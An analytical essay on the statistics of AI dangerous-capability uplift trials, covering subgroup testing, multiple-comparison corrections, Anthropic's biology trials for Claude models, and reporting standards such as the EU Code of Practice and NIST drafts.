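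Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology thresholds mention neither an average nor a best case. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic training, and OpenAI asks whether it gives them "meaningful counterfactual assistance". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, points out that OpenAI's wording could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people had the relevant background, 0.01% would be 100 people. A trial would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person.

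One criterion for OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber is working attacks on many hardened systems, so a single success doesn't meet it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also gives a second criterion, which doesn't require success on many systems. A model meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

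Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to additional expected harm on a severe scale. This is a sensible standard, but an uplift trial alone cannot show whether a model meets it, because the trial measures only the chance of success, which is one part of expected harm.

The thresholds also use a different baseline from trials whose control groups use today's internet. OpenAI measures help relative to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. As AI-written explanations spread online, the control groups in these trials will do better and the measured uplift will shrink, even if the model is just as helpful as before.

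In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI acted before establishing that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, so it matters what evidence would be enough to rule a danger out.

### When to correct for the number of tests

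Suppose a developer tests whether AI gives uplift on five topics. To claim uplift on at least one, the developer needs only one of the five tests to succeed, so it has to correct for the number of topics tested.

To claim that every topic is below a danger level, the developer needs all five tests to succeed. Berger (1982), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, showed that this kind of claim needs no correction. Factories face the same problem when a batch of upholstery fabric has to meet one standard for strength and another for fire resistance. The proof is short:

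1. Suppose the claim is false. Then at least one topic, for example the third, is really at or above the danger level.
2. The test of that topic wrongly passes it with a probability of at most α, the error rate that the developer chose.
3. The developer makes the false claim only if all five topics pass, including the third. The probability of a false claim is therefore also at most α.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The proof works even if the results on different topics are correlated, for example because the same people did every task. A Bonferroni correction would only make it harder to clear a safe model.

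Developers also claim that a model cannot enable an attack because at least one necessary step is still out of reach. If they test every step and rely on whichever one looks hardest, a single favorable result out of many is again enough to support the claim, so they need to correct for the number of steps they tested.

| Claim | Tests that must succeed | Correction needed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives uplift on at least one topic | Any one | Yes |
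| AI is below the danger level on every topic | All | No |
| At least one necessary step is out of reach | Any one | Yes |

To show that every topic is safe, a developer needs the upper end of each topic's confidence interval for uplift to be below the danger level. Finding no significant uplift with strictly corrected tests does not establish this.

### What passes and what fails

Suppose the danger level is a 10-point rise in success, and equal numbers of participants do each of five tasks. The pooled rise is 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 7. The interval's upper bound is below 10, so the pooled result passes.

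Each task has a fifth of the participants, so its margin of error is √5 times as large, or 8.9 points instead of 4. One task shows a rise of 8 points. Its upper bound is 8 + 8.9 = 16.9, so it fails, and the developer cannot claim that every task is below the danger level.

The other four tasks show an average rise of 1.75 points, and many of them would fail too, because a task passes only if its measured rise is below 10 − 8.9 = 1.1 points. The table shows how often a model would pass each kind of test, assuming errors on different tasks are independent.

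| True uplift | Pooled test | Test of every task, same sample | Test of every task, five times the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on any task | 99.8% | 7% | 99% |
| 3 points on every task | 93% | 0.4% | 69% |
| 20 points on one task, none on the rest | 84% | Almost never | Almost never |

The pooled test would usually clear a model that gives twice the dangerous amount of help on one task. Testing each task separately would almost never clear that model, but with the same sample it would clear a model that gives no help on any task only 7% of the time. A regulator who required separate tests without larger trials would learn little from a failure, because even harmless models would usually fail.

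Measuring each of the five tasks as precisely as the pooled result takes five times as many participants. If about 20% of people succeed without AI, the pooled test in this example needs about 800 people per arm, and testing each task separately needs about 4,000. A developer could instead have the same 800 people per arm do all five tasks, which would avoid recruiting more people but require each person to work five times as long.

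### Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had a numerical danger level for its test of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan. The control group used basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the main steps. The institute compared seven AI developers and listed no such trial for the other six.

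Anthropic reported the results as average scores:

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of at least 5 times would create significant additional risk, and that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was just within the acceptable range.

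The margin was too small for a trial of this size. If each group had nine people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio would run from about 1.7 to 3.8. An upper bound of 2.8 would have required nearly 120 people per group. Under the same assumptions, the interval for Sonnet 4 would end at about 2.6, just inside the acceptable range.

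Using a ratio also made the 5-times level impossible to reach, because the control average was 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high. Anthropic could have avoided this by also setting a danger level in percentage points, or for the share of plans good enough to work.

The average score also hid differences between the steps. According to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, experts who tested Opus 4 for dangerous abilities found substantially increased risk in "certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". But the model made critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding. A plan that scores 63% could be slightly flawed throughout, or excellent except for one missing step that makes it useless.

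When Anthropic released Opus 4, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep the existing safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. Anthropic later wrote that it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It released Sonnet 4 with the existing safeguards.

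The new safeguards were meant to make the model harder to misuse and to protect its weights, the numbers that define a trained model, from sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. They included classifiers that block dangerous conversations. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company had begun this work before any model required it. This preparation made a cautious decision easier, because Anthropic did not have to delay the release to build the safeguards.

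Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows why the company could not rely on simpler tests. Most public multiple-choice benchmarks on biological risk had become too easy, because AI models clearly outscored human experts and came near the maximum score. High scores on these tests also can't show whether someone could carry out the work.

The decision was reasonable, and the trial supports it better than the ratio of 2.53 alone does. Anthropic needed evidence that the uplift was acceptable, and a trial with fewer than a dozen people per group could not provide it. But the trial treated the plan as a single task. If different biological agents require different plans, the average could have hidden a much larger uplift for one of them.

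### How newer system cards use small trials

Anthropic's later trials with people have covered more kinds of work but are still small. For Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic ran a trial of virology protocols. *Section 2*, a summary of the card's risk chapter, gives average scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for Mythos Preview used as an agent. It also reports an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6.

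Critical failures are a useful measure because a single one can ruin a plan. If they were scattered at random among the plans, about 1.4% of those made with Mythos Preview would have had none, compared with 0.14% for Opus 4.6. A drop of about a third in the average number of failures per plan would then mean ten times as many plans without any. Real failures may cluster in the worst plans, so it would be better to report how many plans had none.

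In June, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by comparing seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. There are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten, so even if the three controls had the three lowest scores, the one-sided p-value would be 1/120, or about 0.008. That is too high to pass a Bonferroni correction for more than six tests. A trial this small can detect only very large effects, so it can't support a claim that uplift is small.

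In a biology exercise, five teams of three worked out catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. Every plan had critical gaps. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, with the most for delivery and dissemination and the least for acquisition and production. The company ranked the steps in words but did not give a number for each. The main chemistry experts also found the uplift "concentrated in a few areas", such as choosing between candidate agents.

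The automated tests in the same card used several different standards:

| Test | Standard for notable or worrying ability | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and modelling RNA sequences | Average above the 75th percentile of human participants; a higher level is the top participant | Average above the 75th percentile; one run beat the best human design |
| Two long virology tasks | Score above 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
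| Evading checks on DNA orders, low concern | Success for all 10 pathogens, each by at least one method | 2 of 10 |
| Evading checks on DNA orders, high concern | Success against all screening methods for at least one pathogen | Not reported separately |

The high-concern level for DNA orders depends on the model's best result, because success with one pathogen is enough to reach it. The low-concern level requires success with all ten, although an attacker would need only one, so a model could fall short of that level and still be useful to an attacker. For RNA design, Anthropic compared averages with its benchmarks but also reported the best run.

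Anthropic's evidence that Mythos 5 might pass the threshold for new weapons came mainly from a harmless exercise on crop disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist. If all six teams had been equally good, this would happen by chance 20% of the time. The exercise also had no group without AI, so the result only weakly supports the idea that the model made up for missing expertise.

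Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold because the model did not replace "most forms of world-class human expertise", though it thought the model might now do so in a few areas. The policy defines the threshold as replacing one of a small number of leading specialists, but does not state whether one speciality is enough. Anthropic evidently treated success in a few areas as insufficient.

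This conclusion is defensible if a new weapon requires many kinds of expertise and the model supplies only some of them. It is less reassuring if a well-resourced team already has the rest. Anthropic also restricted access rather than relying on its conclusion alone. It added classifiers to Fable 5, the generally available version of the model, to restrict advanced biological research, and gave only vetted users access to the full abilities.

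Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 claimed that the model lacked a necessary ability, citing weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the previous model, several of which had not improved. Anthropic had named such weaknesses, including poor strategic judgement, before seeing the new results, so they were more convincing than a weakness chosen afterwards. Users might still work around them or find the missing skill elsewhere.

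An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that this model probably did not cross the threshold. But it warned that the decision might rest on fewer than ten experts, including just three for chemical weapons, and that nobody outside the company had checked it. It also estimated that humans in the RNA task had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, by cost. If a model's budget is too small, either its average or its best result could understate what an attacker could get from it.

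For the newest version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described both the best single report from another expert exercise and overall impressions. According to the card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that matching the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model did not cross the threshold but asked what higher number would have done so.

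The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* argues that these assessments have drifted from formal tests to "vibe checks" because models keep exceeding the test standards. Experts can notice things that a numerical test misses. But without a stated limit, a company can treat each new result as a modest increase over the previous model and never decide that the total increase has become dangerous.

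Anthropic already applies its protections against known weapons to the models it treats as capable of helping novices, so it sometimes analyses that threshold in less detail. This is a sensible use of limited testing time if the safeguards work. If they fail, the size of the largest uplift matters, because it determines how much damage someone who bypasses them could do.

### What the reporting rules ask for

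The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary set of rules that companies can follow to show they comply with European AI law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The code asks signatories to assess risks from weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Each identified risk has to be acceptable, so a company cannot offset a dangerous result in cyber with a good one in biology.

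This follows the logic of an intersection-union test, but only across broad kinds of risk. The code does not require a separate result for every weapon, skill level or country. It calls for a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the possibility that testers did not bring out a model's full abilities. It does not set the margin's size, and companies may express their risk estimates in numbers or words.

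Companies that sign the code must also define measurable risk tiers in their frameworks, so some of the criteria exist before a test, but they don't have to register each trial and its main analysis in advance. They must give regulators random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help outsiders judge the quality of a test, but a small random sample will usually miss a rare dangerous answer.

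The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on automated benchmarks. Its draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators define their objectives before choosing benchmarks, quantify uncertainty and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. These practices would improve many system cards, but the draft sets no rules for trials with people and does not require companies to report results for the worst subgroup.

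A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger set of questions it represents. If a model always solves the same 25 of 50 tasks and always fails the other 25, it will score exactly 50% on every run. But if the tasks are a random sample of a larger set, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on that set is about 36% to 64%. A company that reports only the variation between runs would overstate the precision of its estimate for the larger set.

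STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for chemical and biological tests, comes closest to covering all three issues. It asks companies to report performance statistics with their uncertainty and the number of runs, and to explain how a test relates to a particular threat. It also asks what results would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether the company decided this in advance. But the mean and maximum over several runs do not show which topics or users produced the strongest effects.

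When Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations in October 2024, it explained that tests fixed far in advance could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed often. These are good reasons to keep updating the tests, but not to choose the main outcome or the danger level after seeing the results. A company can register both shortly before a trial begins and still report anything unexpected as exploratory.

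A practical rule would have the company publish a table with one row for each planned topic and kind of user. Each row would show the number of people or attempts, the result with and without AI, and a confidence interval. The company would mark which comparisons it had planned and state the danger level next to them. Readers could then judge claims of uplift or safety without accepting the company's choice of average.

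### Objections to publishing every subgroup

Detailed results could help attackers. They could learn from a table which step AI helps with most, and a table showing that a safeguard fails on a particular topic would be worse. Companies can often publish the numbers under neutral labels, as with cyber tasks, and give the full descriptions to governments and independent reviewers. In some cases even a general label would reveal too much. But Anthropic had already named the steps with the most and least uplift for Mythos 5, so adding confidence intervals to that ranking would probably have revealed little more.

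Anthropic's policy guards somewhat against excessive secrecy by requiring the company to disclose when it removes information from a public risk report. The company also aims to explain why, and at least 200 employees receive the complete version. But outside review is mandatory only if the removed information is important and the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's oversight trust can request a review in other cases. A company could also apply mandatory outside review to biology, with reviewers checking whether the public average fairly represents the hidden results.

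Publishing the full table does carry the risk that journalists and critics will pick out the largest number and cause unnecessary alarm, especially when many subgroups are small. Withholding the table doesn't solve this, because the company can then choose which results to feature and has an incentive to pick reassuring ones. If the full table is public, others can see how many comparisons were made, correct for them and calculate partially pooled estimates. The company can also publish those estimates next to the raw ones, so that readers don't see the most extreme result on its own.

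Cost limits how often a company can run trials large enough to give precise results for each subgroup. Active Site's laboratory study cost $1.9 million, and five times as many participants might have cost nearly $10 million if costs rose in proportion. A company can't spend that on every model and every topic. But it can publish subgroup results from an existing trial at little cost, even when they are too imprecise to support a conclusion. It needs precise results for every subgroup only if it claims that every subgroup is safe.

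Companies can also test in two stages, as researchers do with drug side effects. They first use cheap automated tests and small expert studies to choose topics, then run larger trials on those topics. If a topic is still too expensive or dangerous to test properly, they can apply safeguards and report that they have not ruled out the danger, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.
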